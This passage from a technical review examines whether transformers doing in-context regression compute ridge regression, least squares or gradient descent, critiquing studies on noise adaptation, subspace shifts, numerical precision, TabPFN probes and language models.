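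Prompts with many examples are poor tests of which predictor a network matches, because both predictors come close to the true weights on listed tasks. In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, the component that separated the predictors depended mostly on predictions made after two to four examples.

### Noise that differs between prompts

The ridge formula also needs the right λ, which depends on the noise variance. If the noise differs from prompt to prompt, the network has to infer it from the examples. For standard Gaussian weights, the Bayes-optimal solution averages the ridge solutions for all possible noise levels,

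ŵ = Σ p(σ | X, y) (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

with an integral in place of the sum if σ can take any value in a range.

Suppose σ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the prompt has one example with input 1 and output y. The variance of y is 2 if σ = 1 and 10 if σ = 3, and the ridge weights are y/2 and y/10 respectively. For y = 2, the two noise levels are about equally probable and ŵ = 0.601. For y = 6, the higher level is almost certain and ŵ = 0.604. Ridge with any fixed λ would triple the weight when the output triples, but ŵ hardly changes because a large output suggests the higher noise level.

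Vladymyrov and colleagues, whose proof that GD++ converges quickly came up earlier, trained linear transformers on such problems. The problems had 10 inputs and 20 examples, with σ drawn either uniformly from zero to a maximum or from a short list of values. The networks had one to seven layers with a single attention head each, and came in three versions:

- The full version could learn any attention matrices.
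- The diagonal version could learn only diagonal matrices, with one shared value for all the inputs and another for the output.
- The GD++ version was restricted further, so that each layer could only rescale the inputs and take a gradient step.

The researchers compared them with three baselines that use the exact ridge formula. Constant ridge applies one tuned λ to every prompt. Adaptive ridge estimates the noise variance from the errors of an OLS fit. Tuned adaptive ridge also multiplies that estimate by a tuned factor and caps it.

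The table gives each method's squared error minus that of ridge regression with the true σ. No method that has to infer σ can be expected to reach zero. The networks have seven layers, and each result is the best of five training runs.

| Method | σ up to 3 | σ up to 5 | σ up to 7 | σ is 1 or 3 | σ is 1, 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.025 | **0.047** | **0.057** | **0.010** | **0.035** |
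| Diagonal | 0.027 | **0.047** | 0.059 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| GD++ | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Constant ridge | 0.161 | 0.365 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Adaptive ridge | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Tuned adaptive ridge | **0.023** | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.054 |

The full and diagonal networks beat every baseline except tuned adaptive ridge, which was slightly better when the maximum σ was 3 or less. The GD++ networks did almost exactly as well as constant ridge, and their errors varied with the noise level in the same way, which suggests that they use a single compromise λ.

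Vladymyrov and colleagues showed only that their networks beat baselines that are not optimal. They describe the problem as having "no obvious closed-form solution" and did not compare the networks with the Bayes-optimal average. For two or three noise levels, that average has a closed form, so the comparison would be easy.

### The algorithm in the diagonal networks

A layer with diagonal matrices depends on only four numbers, a, b, c and e. Let S, m and q stand for XᵀX, Xᵀy and Σy², recalculated from the current values of x and y at each layer. The layer then performs

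x ← x + aSx + bym and y ← y + c(mᵀx) + eqy.

The same rules apply to the new input, whose y starts at zero and ends as the negative of the prediction. The terms with a and c make up GD++. The other two terms let the network respond to noise, but GD++ lacks both and fails to adapt.

The term with e multiplies each y, including the running prediction, by 1 + eq. If e is negative, this shrinks the prediction more for prompts with larger outputs. Ridge also shrinks the prediction in a similar way when there are many examples, because XᵀX is close to nI and the ridge weights are close to n/(n + σ²) times the OLS weights. With 20 examples, that factor is 0.95 for σ = 1 and 0.69 for σ = 3.

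Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for two noise levels as the number of examples goes to infinity. They scaled the inputs so that XᵀX approaches the identity matrix, which means that ridge multiplies the moment vector by 1/(1 + σ²). This factor is 0.5 for σ = 1 and 0.1 for σ = 3. A gradient step followed by a rescaling can multiply the vector by 0.55 − 0.05σ², which is correct for both. But it gives 0.35 instead of 0.2 for σ = 2, and −0.25 instead of 0.06 for σ = 4. A network could therefore be exact on its training distribution without implementing a general rule for noise. In the experiment where σ was 1 or 3, the full network had lower error at those two levels, but the diagonal network did better at levels that were not in the training data.

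The term with b changes the size of the next gradient step. Suppose one layer uses only b and the next only c. The first layer adds bym to the inputs of each example, and the second then computes c(1 + bΣy²)mᵀx instead of c(mᵀx). With a negative b, larger outputs lead to a smaller step, which resembles stopping gradient descent early when the data are noisy. Vladymyrov and colleagues drop part of the product and give the factor as 1 + bΣr², where r is the error of the OLS fit on each example. Without that approximation, the factor contains all of Σy², which includes signal as well as noise. With ten standard Gaussian weights, the signal contributes about 10 to the variance of y, as much as noise with σ = 3.2. Σy² measures noise better in later layers, after earlier ones have subtracted a prediction from each y.

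Both terms thus rely on Σy², which ridge with a fixed λ never uses. In a less restricted network, researchers could probe for Σy², or replace it with its value from a noisier prompt and check whether the prediction shrinks. Vladymyrov and colleagues did not run these tests. The trained matrices of their full networks were mostly diagonal, but they believe the full and diagonal networks compute different things despite their similar errors.

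### Choosing a target

Researchers should therefore derive the best predictor for the problems the network trained on, accounting for the number of distinct weight vectors and anything that varies between prompts. If the weights come from a list, they should also derive the best predictor for the distribution from which the list was drawn, because a network may learn either predictor. They can then test the network on prompts for which the predictors give different outputs, such as 3 and 6 in the examples above.

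A network with few layers may still be unable to match the best predictor. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) makes this point about classification, where a linear transformer needs enough layers to match the best classifier for every covariance matrix. In the mixed-noise experiments with σ up to 5, the diagonal network's excess error fell from 0.906 with one layer to 0.242 with two, 0.118 with three and 0.059 with four.

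With one layer, the full, diagonal and GD++ networks had almost identical errors because only c affects the answer. The term with e multiplies a prediction that is still zero, and the term with b changes inputs that no later layer uses. The right target for the one-layer network is therefore a gradient step with a single step size, even though the best predictor for its training problems adjusts to the noise in each prompt.

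## Shifted inputs and numerical precision as tests of least squares

The least-squares formula works for any inputs and weights, so a network that computes it should also solve regression problems unlike those it trained on. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* and concluded that neither ordinary least squares nor gradient descent can explain what their transformers do.

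### Training on half of the space

The experiments used the task of Garg and colleagues, with 20-dimensional inputs, up to 40 noiseless examples and a 12-layer transformer. The 20-dimensional space was split at random into two orthogonal ten-dimensional subspaces, A and B. In one experiment, the inputs always lay in A during training, while the regression weights could point anywhere. In the other, the weights lay in A and the inputs could point anywhere. Each prompt had its own weights in both experiments.

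Hill and colleagues then tested the input-restricted network on prompts with inputs in A, B and the full space. It did well in A, but its error rose sharply in B and in the full space, where OLS still works. The weight-restricted network failed in nearly the same way when the test weights lay in B.

In a blending experiment, they multiplied each input's A component by t and its B component by 1 − t. The network's error grew gradually as t fell from 1 to 0. They also compared the network with projected OLS, which discards the B components and fits the A components to the unchanged outputs. The network's errors did not match this baseline's either, so they concluded that the network was not simply running OLS on the familiar A components.

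Even without a shift, the network's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of OLS once there were enough examples to determine the weights. But the same was true of the ridge baseline, which uses an exact formula. For example, if the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the noiseless outputs 2, 4 and 6, ridge with λ = 0.01 gives a weight of 28/14.01 = 1.9986 instead of 2. The squared error of that weight is 0.000002, while OLS is wrong only by rounding error. A large gap from OLS on noiseless data therefore doesn't rule out a closed-form solution.

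### A structured prior produces the same failure

The weight experiment has a simple alternative explanation. Suppose there are two inputs and the weights in every training problem have the form (w₁, 0), where w₁ is Gaussian with variance 1. If the outputs include a little noise of variance λ, the Bayes-optimal weights are

ŵ = (Σx₁y/(Σx₁² + λ), 0).

This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each weight and an infinite penalty on the second. The table compares it with OLS for two examples with inputs (1, 1) and (2, −1), using a negligible λ.

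| True weights | Outputs | OLS weights | Weights under the structured prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 and 4 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 2 and −2 | (0, 2) | (−0.4, 0) |

In the second row, the correct prediction for a new input of (1, 1) is 2, but the closed-form solution under the structured prior gives −0.4. A network could compute that solution exactly and still fail the test in the orthogonal subspace.

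The structured prior also does better than OLS on the training problems. After the first example in the first row, it gives the right weights, while OLS gives (1, 1). As *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) points out, the outputs in such problems depend only on the inputs' projection onto the weight subspace. With 20 inputs and weights in A, ten examples are therefore enough to determine the weights, while OLS on all 20 inputs would still miss half of the variance.

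Hill and colleagues' results suggest that their networks exploited this. They trained networks on weight subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, and each network's error levelled off when the number of examples reached the dimension of its subspace. OLS on all 20 inputs would have needed 20 examples whatever the subspace's dimension.

They also estimated a weight-restricted network's implicit weights, using the same method as Akyürek and colleagues. These had an average norm of 0.35 in A and 0.04 in B. The norm in A is surprisingly small, since weights from the training distribution have an average norm of about 3.1, and the paper doesn't explain why. Still, the norm is larger in A than in B, as the structured prior predicts.

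Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, calculated the error for the best possible layer of linear attention. If the training weights fill a subspace of dimension q and the test weights lie at an angle θ to it, the error for long prompts approaches

q sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the noise variance. For q = 10, no noise and an angle of 90°, the error is 10, the same as for a network that always answers zero. A six-layer transformer with softmax attention converged to the predicted errors too. Kwon and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning. But the predictor with the structured prior has the same error, so the limitation comes from the training problems. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) derives an explicit error for one layer of softmax attention, which also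 depends on the geometry of the shift.

Hill and colleagues used no noise in their main experiments, so the example's outputs of 2 and −2 cannot occur together under the training distribution, because no single w₁ fits both. The training loss depends only on prompts that can occur, so a network could return anything for this prompt and still be optimal.

Hill and colleagues trained one network on noisy outputs from the full space. On noiseless test prompts, its error was similar to ridge regression's and higher than OLS's. This further supports their argument that training shapes the solution, but it is also what the ridge formula predicts for a network trained on noisy outputs.

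*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a paper about specialised machine learning models, interprets their findings as consistent with memorisation rather than learning an algorithm. But memorising the training problems would not fully explain the results, because the networks also did well on new weight vectors within the training distribution. They appear to have learned the subspace containing the weights.

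### Inputs in unfamiliar directions

This objection applies only partly to the input experiment. There the weights are Gaussian in all 20 dimensions, and OLS on all 20 inputs is Bayes-optimal for the training prompts. OLS would also solve the prompts in B, so the prior over weights is no reason to ignore B. The network's failure on those prompts is therefore good evidence that it does not apply the OLS formula to the full input vectors.

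Failure on shifted inputs is much weaker evidence that the network lacks the formula altogether. If every training input has the form (x₁, 0), OLS on both inputs and OLS on x₁ alone make the same predictions for every training prompt. Both have the lowest possible loss, so minimising the loss does not favour the one that generalises.

Suppose a researcher rotates each test input before giving it to the network, so that B maps onto A. The outputs stay the same, and the prompt becomes an ordinary training problem, which the network can solve. The network can therefore still do ten-dimensional regression, whatever algorithm it uses, and it might fail on the unrotated inputs because they do not reach that algorithm in a usable form. Full-space prompts are different because they have 20 unknown weights, but a network that had learned a formula for ten inputs would fail on those as well.

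Research on simpler networks suggests how the unfamiliar components might interfere. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that if the training data lie in a subspace and there is no regularisation, gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights for directions outside that subspace. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) explains that the network's output for inputs with components in those directions then depends on the random initial values of those weights.

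Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can remove these leftovers. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives the rate at which this happens in deep linear networks. But Hill and colleagues used a decay of at most 10⁻⁶ and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which would shrink a weight by at most 0.005% over 500,000 steps. That may be why turning the decay on or off made no appreciable difference. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales the update for each parameter separately, so it can change the weights for unfamiliar directions, but these changes don't help the network learn the correct response to them.

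The B components therefore probably disturb the network's activations arbitrarily. This could explain why the network did not match projected OLS, which removes those components entirely. The comparison rules out a network that uses only the A components, but not one that runs least squares on the output of its first layer.

The blending experiment also changed the size of the familiar A component, which at t = 0.5 is half as large as in training. This does not affect OLS, but Hill and colleagues found that rescaling all the inputs made their transformers' errors grow rapidly. Training on inputs at one, two and three times the usual size substantially reduced the problem. A cleaner version of the blending experiment would keep the A component at full size and gradually add the B component.

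### Two stable directions in the last layer

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the shift in the network's activations. For each prompt, they collected the activations at all input positions just before the readout, the linear map that produces the prediction. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds orthogonal directions and ranks them by singular value, the size of the activations along each direction.

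For prompts in A, the first two singular values were much larger than the rest, and the first two directions were almost the same for every prompt. The researchers call this pattern a spectral signature. For prompts in B or the full space, the singular values decreased more slowly and the leading directions varied. A transformer trained on the full space showed the signature for prompts in both A and B.

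The two directions seem to contain the network's answer. When the researchers kept only the activations' components along them, the resulting vectors had 98.5% of their original size. The predictions changed by a mean squared difference of 0.195, compared with a variance of 10 for the outputs of prompts in A. About 90% of the readout vector's squared length lay along the first two directions for prompts in A, compared with 35% for prompts in B.

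The readout needs only one number at each position, so one direction would be enough to carry the prediction. The second direction may exist because of layer normalisation. If the activation vector has a fixed length, it cannot grow with the prediction, but it can rotate within a plane. The signature shows how the network stores its answer but reveals little about how the network computed it, since a network that ran OLS could have the same signature.

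The signature separates familiar from unfamiliar prompts well. Hill and colleagues took reference directions from a pool of 20 prompts and measured how closely each new prompt's first two directions matched them. They fitted a Gaussian to the results for prompts in A and marked the region that should contain 95% of such prompts. That region contained 94% of new prompts in A and 19% of those in B. For the transformer trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%.

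The signature predicts the size of the error less well. The sum of the two squared similarities had a correlation of −0.557 with a prompt's average loss, so it accounts for about 31% of the variation. This may overstate its predictive value, because the calculation pooled prompts from A and B, which differ in both the signature and the loss. That difference would produce a correlation even if the signature predicted nothing within either group. Hill and colleagues did not report a separate correlation for each group.

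A network can succeed even when its activations differ between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that represent the two kinds of task in nearly orthogonal subspaces. This separation was absent early in training and formed as the transformers learned to extrapolate.

Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked the language model Qwen3-4B to decode words whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet. The model decoded 43% correctly for a shift of 13, which is common in online text, and 10% for a shift of 4. The leading directions were less stable for the rarer shift. The researchers describe this analysis as preliminary.

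### Generalising beyond the training weights

Other transformers have passed a different shift test. In *Specialization-Generalization Transition in Exemplar-Based In-Context Learning*, Goddard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on weight vectors from part of a sphere and tested them on the rest. The full version of the study, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, describes that part as a cap containing all unit vectors within a certain angle of a central one. The main experiments used ten inputs and 50 examples.

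Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even on weights pointing almost directly away from the cap's centre. With a noise variance of 0.25, this threshold was about 135°. Neither the number of inputs nor the depth of the network, which ranged from two to ten layers, noticeably affected the threshold.

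A structured prior cannot explain this success. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages over weight vectors in the cap, so with many examples it approaches the vector in the cap that fits best. The transformers did much better than this predictor on weights outside the cap. After training on wide caps, their errors were similar to those of OLS but, unlike those of OLS, did not fall to zero after ten noiseless examples. These networks had learned a more general solution than their training problems required.

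Goddard and colleagues measure the similarity of two regression problems by the inner product of their weight vectors. They suggest that Hill and colleagues' networks failed because the inner product of orthogonal vectors is zero. Kwon and colleagues explain the failure better: networks generalise within the span of their training weight vectors, which is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. Any cap spans the whole space, but B lies outside the span of the weight vectors in A.

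Kwon and colleagues tested this by drawing training weights from either of two orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces, then testing on combinations of the two that never occurred in training. With long prompts, the error came close to zero for both linear attention and a softmax transformer. The transformer's result is more informative, because the best linear layer depends only on the covariance of the training weights, which does not distinguish the two subspaces from the ten-dimensional space they span.

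However, the span can't be the whole explanation, because a 15° cap also spans the whole space, and networks trained on it failed outside the cap. Inside the cap, they did better than OLS when given few examples, which suggests they had learned to use the cap as a prior.

Shift tests on other tasks have given similar results. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers given unfamiliar kinds of function behaved as if they were fitting a kind they had seen in training. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) used a classification task in which the best decision depends on a known likelihood ratio. When the researchers tripled a nuisance shift in the data, accuracy fell from 78% to 64%, and the correlation between the network's output and the log of that ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. They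 interpret this as a sign that the network approximates the formula locally.

Hagiwara's small networks would be good candidates for such a test, because the construction with layer normalisation predicts the right answer even for a new input far from the examples. Hagiwara left this to future work.

### How precisely transformers solve least squares

Numerical precision provides another test. On noiseless problems with enough examples, gradient descent can reduce the error until only rounding error remains. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers' mean squared error levelled off near 10⁻⁵, about nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent's. The transformers also struggled to learn precise multiplication, an operation that both gradient descent and the ridge formula require.

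In later work by the same group, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, the deepest transformers reached an error of about 10⁻⁸ on problems with five inputs and 20 examples, whereas rounding in the arithmetic they used would allow about 10⁻¹⁴. Their error at first fell faster with depth than that of gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had found, but going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference.

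The researchers concluded that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms, which is correct if an algorithm must reach this precision. But a network could follow an algorithm's steps with slightly inaccurate operations. Akyürek and colleagues' hand-built ridge update follows the formula, yet its product of 0.02 and 0.03 is wrong by 0.07%. Squaring that relative error gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷, already far above the rounding limit.

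*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* provides evidence that such inaccuracies matter. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with errors of 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer's error on multiplication got no lower than 10⁻⁶. The paper also proves that a single softmax attention head cannot square its inputs exactly.

Training can also limit precision, even when a network is able to represent a precise algorithm. The researchers built a network from gated convolutions, which multiply numbers exactly, and showed that suitable weights could run gradient descent with an error of about 10⁻¹³. When they trained the network on least squares in the standard way, the error fell only to about 10⁻⁵, no better than a transformer's.

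### When approximation becomes failure

The error's growth under a shift is harder to dismiss. When the researchers multiplied the true weights, and therefore the outputs, by ten, a transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. The squared error of gradient descent stopped after a fixed number of steps would rise by a factor of only 100, because its predictions are proportional to the outputs. The same is true of ridge regression, including the version with a structured prior, so none of these methods can explain the result if the network runs them accurately.

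Approximate multiplication could explain part of the failure on shifted inputs. In Akyürek and colleagues' construction, replacing 0.02 × 0.03 with 0.02 × 0.3 makes the squared error about 200,000 times as large. A network built to run the ridge update would therefore also fail the test if its outputs went far outside its designed range. Such a network implements the algorithm only within a limited range, which is a weaker claim than saying it has learned least squares.

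To study precision separately from the problem of finding an algorithm, the researchers trained three-layer networks to output a single gradient of the squared error. During training, they adjusted the learning rate according to how well gradients from different batches agreed, and averaged successive updates to reduce noise. Networks with gated convolutions and networks with linear attention both reached errors of about 10⁻¹³. When the researchers ran gradient descent with the networks' outputs in place of the true gradients, the solutions had an error of about 10⁻¹². Networks trained to perform four steps of gradient descent at once reached an error of 10⁻¹⁰.

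On larger outputs, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems was 10,000 times smaller for the gated convolutions than for the transformer. The linear-attention network did almost as badly as the transformer, and its repeated steps eventually diverged. High precision on familiar problems therefore does not prove that a network has learned a general algorithm, even when researchers train it on that algorithm's output and its layers can represent the calculation exactly.

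An intervention could help distinguish a network that approximates the proposed algorithm from one that uses an unrelated method. If researchers can identify where the network multiplies two numbers, they can replace its approximate product with the exact one. If the network is running the proposed algorithm and this product limits its precision, the error should fall, and it should grow more slowly as outputs exceed those seen in training.

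## Pretrained models: TabPFN and language models given numbers

Researchers designed the training problems for most of the networks described so far, so they could work out the best predictor in advance. Doing so is much harder for pretrained models. TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, learned from a large collection of artificial tables of many kinds, and language models learned mostly from text, but both can do in-context regression.

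### How TabPFN makes a prediction

TabPFN takes a table of labelled rows and some new rows, and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. Its training tables come from structural causal models, in which random rules generate some columns from others. Training pushes TabPFN towards the Bayes-optimal predictor for this mixture of tables, just as training on Gaussian linear problems pushes a model towards ridge regression. TabPFN's target has no simple formula, and it differs from ridge because many of the rules are nonlinear. On a linear table with many rows and little noise, however, its predictions are close to those of OLS.

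Version 2 of TabPFN gives each row one activation vector per input and another for the label, with a placeholder where the label is unknown. Each layer applies feature attention, which moves information between the columns of a single row, and sample attention, which moves it between rows. Computing a regression formula would require both, because feature attention can bring a row's inputs and label together, but only sample attention can add up their products over all the rows.

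### Two ways to probe for coefficients

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) tests whether TabPFN v2 encodes the coefficients α and β in z = αx + βy, where x and y are inputs and z is the label.

Gupta and colleagues first ran TabPFN on many separate tables, each with its own coefficients α and β. At a given layer, they joined the activations for all the rows of a table into one long vector, then trained a probe to predict α and β from it. The probe did poorly even on the tables it was trained on. They concluded that TabPFN encodes the coefficients differently for each table.

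The design of the probe could also explain the failure. For a table with 100 rows and three vectors of 192 numbers per row (192 is the width of the later TabPFN-2.5), the probe would have 57,600 inputs. A linear probe with more inputs than training examples can normally fit its training targets exactly, even random ones. Poor training accuracy therefore suggests a problem with how the researchers fitted the probe, unless they used tens of thousands of tables. The probe also had separate weights for each row, although the row order is arbitrary. Akyürek and colleagues' probes averaged over positions, which would have suited this task better.

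Scaling could be another cause. TabPFN normalises the inputs. If the software also standardises the labels, tables with the coefficients (2, 1) and (4, 2) become identical before they reach the network, so no probe could distinguish them.

Gupta and colleagues then combined the datasets into one large table and added an input u, whose value determines which pair of coefficients applies to a row. They ran TabPFN on this table and trained a probe on its activations for individual test rows, leaving out the vector for u. The probe predicted the coefficients well, including on rows it had not seen. Its R² rose sharply at layer 6 and fell at the last layer.

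However, the switch value u already identifies the coefficients. Leaving out its vector does not remove this information, because predicting the label requires u and feature attention can copy it to the other vectors in the row. The probe could therefore identify a row's dataset and look up the coefficients it had learned for that dataset.

For example, suppose the switch values 1, 2 and 3 stand for an α of 2, −1 and 0.5. If the activations contain u and u², then the linear probe

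9.5 − 9.75u + 2.25u²

gives the right α for all three. It also works on new rows, because they use the same three switch values. With more datasets, the probe would need more nonlinear functions of u, which a wide network can easily supply. But for a new switch value of 4, this probe would predict 6.5 whatever the true α was.

Gupta and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They say the successful probes probably rely on signatures of each dataset instead of decoding the coefficients, though they still list linearly decodable coefficients among their findings. The rise at layer 6 fits both explanations, because at that layer TabPFN might infer α from other rows with the same switch value, or it might only spread the switch value across the row.

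They also found that probes with more hidden layers did worse, and took this as evidence that the encoding is linear. A larger probe can imitate a linear one, so its lower score must come from overfitting or difficulty in training. The result shows that a linear map is enough to read the information, but it doesn't show whether the information is a coefficient or a dataset label.

Two controls would help. Researchers could test the probe on switch values left out of its training data. They could also replace the probe's targets with random numbers, one for each switch value. A probe that recognises datasets would predict the random numbers just as well as the coefficients.

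### When the answer becomes readable

Gupta and colleagues also used a linear probe to decode the final prediction from the unknown label's vector, and it was accurate from layer 5. The logit lens, which applies the network's own final readout to an earlier layer without new training, did not give the right answer until layer 7 or 8. They concluded that TabPFN computes the answer early and uses the remaining layers to convert it into a form the readout can use.

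For linear relationships, the probe might be doing the calculation itself. In a table with fixed coefficients, z = αx + βy is a linear function of the inputs, so a probe that learns α and β can compute z from just a copy of x and y. In a related experiment, Gupta and colleagues found that probes could decode the inputs from the label's vector by layer 5, the same layer where the answer became readable.

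A task whose answer involves a product of two inputs is more informative, because a linear probe cannot multiply them itself. The probe could also read the answer to such a task at layer 5, so the network had done some of the nonlinear computation by then.

For z = ab + c, probes could decode the product ab from the middle layers, with a sharp rise at layer 6. Gupta and colleagues took this as evidence that TabPFN multiplies before it adds, but a linear probe can also recover the product from the answer and an input, because ab = z − c. A network that reached the answer by interpolating between similar rows would therefore pass the same test without multiplying a by b. The evidence would be stronger if the product had become decodable before the answer, but it did not.

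All of this evidence meets only the first of Kantamneni and colleagues' four criteria, which is that the activations encode the quantity. Gupta and colleagues left interventions for future work.

### Intervening on attention heads in TabPFN-2.5

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026; a different Gupta) carried out such interventions on TabPFN-2.5, the next version of the model. Its regression version has 18 layers, each with three feature-attention heads. They used two kinds of table, both with standard Gaussian inputs. The label was ab + c in one and the square of the sum of 50 inputs in the other.

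They tested each head by ablation and by patching. For ablation, they removed the head's output and measured how much the prediction changed. For patching, they ran the network on a normal table and on a corrupted copy with some inputs shifted, then copied the head's output from the normal run into the corrupted run and measured how much of the original prediction returned.

The table gives the largest ablation effect for each head number, in standard deviations, and the layer where it occurred.

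| Head number | Label is ab + c | Label is the squared sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

Gupta and colleagues describe head 2 as a dominant head whose most important layer shifts from 0 to 16, perhaps because the second task is more complex. But each layer has its own three heads with their own parameters, numbered arbitrarily, so head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 16 are unrelated.

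The finding about head 2 in layer 0 is more reliable, because this head had the largest effect on the first task and nearly the largest, 0.066, on the second. But removing it changed the prediction by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the network does not depend heavily on any one of these heads.

Patching gave less consistent results. For ab + c, patching each head number at its best layer restored similar amounts, between 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations. For the squared sum, patching head 0 at layer 5 recovered 13.2% of the lost difference, but the largest effects of heads 1 and 2 were negative, meaning that patching them moved the prediction further from the original.

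The researchers also copied all the activations at a layer from the normal run and recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer. They considered this consistent with a highly distributed representation, but the experiment's design guarantees this recovery, because every later layer then receives the same input as in the normal run.

They also report that ablating the vector for c changed the prediction by only 1%, which they attribute to c's additive role. Such a small change is surprising, since c accounts for half the variance of ab + c. The preprocessing they describe may explain it. TabPFN-2.5 turns the three inputs into seven numbers (the inputs, a transformed copy of each, and a "fingerprint" of the row), then packs them three to a vector. Unless the software reorders the numbers, none of the vectors belongs to a single input, and the one labelled c contains only the fingerprint.

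In a final experiment, the researchers tried to switch multiplication on by adding a fixed vector to the activations. The vector was the average difference between activations with the original b and with b = 0. Adding it had almost no effect on new rows, and they concluded that TabPFN has no transferable direction for the task. But a fixed vector was unlikely to work, because the required change in the prediction depends on the row. When a = 1, restoring the product should raise the prediction by 1 if b = 1 and lower it by 1 if b = −1.

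The study found nothing resembling a regression formula, but it was not designed to detect one. Both tasks were nonlinear, and the study included no attempt to decode moments, an inverse or coefficients. It also tested only the heads in feature attention, while any sum over labelled rows, such as XᵀX, would have to come from sample attention.

### The claim that language models run gradient descent

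Research on language models started from a different hypothesis, proposed by Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, that the models learn from examples in a prompt by an implicit form of gradient descent. Like von Oswald and colleagues' construction, their argument relies on the fact that linear attention can express a gradient step. They removed the softmax from a language model's attention, so that attending to examples has the same effect as adding an update to a weight matrix, and interpreted this update as a gradient step.

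However, attention without the softmax is equivalent to a weight update whatever the values are. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values contain the example outputs with the sign needed to reduce the squared error, but Dai and colleagues' derivation doesn't require values that reduce any particular loss. With a key of 2 and a query of 4, a value of 3 contributes 24, which is a gradient step of size 1 for an example with input 2 and output 3. A value of −3 contributes −24, which is also equivalent to a weight update but moves the prediction in the wrong direction.

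For evidence, Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters by further training. They tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks. With examples in its prompt, the smaller model correctly answered 85.6% of the questions whose answers fine-tuning on those examples had corrected. But its average accuracy with prompts was already 75.5%, so a large overlap was likely. The changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.186, compared with about zero for random changes.

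*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models, which cannot learn from prompts, and corrected a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had normalised the activation vectors before subtracting the original ones, which can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. With the corrected measure, the average similarity over the five tasks was 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. For changes in attention scores, the similarity was higher for the trained model (0.22) than for the untrained one (0.15).

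Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that fine-tuning updates a layer using gradients that pass back through later layers, but when a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only the output of earlier ones. A version of gradient descent that respects this limit matched prompting better on most measures, though the similarities remained low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raised three objections, which also covered the regression experiments by Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues. The strongest is that the networks in those experiments learned from regression prompts, so their behaviour does not show what a model learns from ordinary text.

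Another objection is that, in a language model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer zeros. This is weaker evidence, because we can rotate the activations of a linear-attention network and adjust its matrices to match, which can replace the zeros with nonzero entries without changing any prediction.

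Finally, LLaMA-7B's answers depended on the order of the examples, whereas the result of a gradient step on all the examples does not. Ridge regression does not depend on order either, because XᵀX and Xᵀy are sums over the examples. A network that is sensitive to order therefore cannot be computing either method exactly, but it could still approximate one of them with errors that depend on position.

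Shen and colleagues also found that prompting and fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities differently. This is good evidence against equating the two. However, they could test only a few choices of which parameters to update, so the model could still be doing gradient descent on some smaller problem internally. All three studies used text classification, so none shows how a language model does numerical regression.

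### Accuracy on numerical examples

In *From Words to Numbers* (2024), Vacareanu and colleagues gave language models numerical examples as text. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results as showing that GPT-4 and Claude 3 outperformed standard supervised methods on certain nonlinear problems. This finding concerns the models' accuracy, not how they reached their answers.

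Akata and colleagues compared newer models with a closed-form solution. They drew random functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a kernel k sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. For noise of variance σ², the Bayes-optimal prediction is

k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

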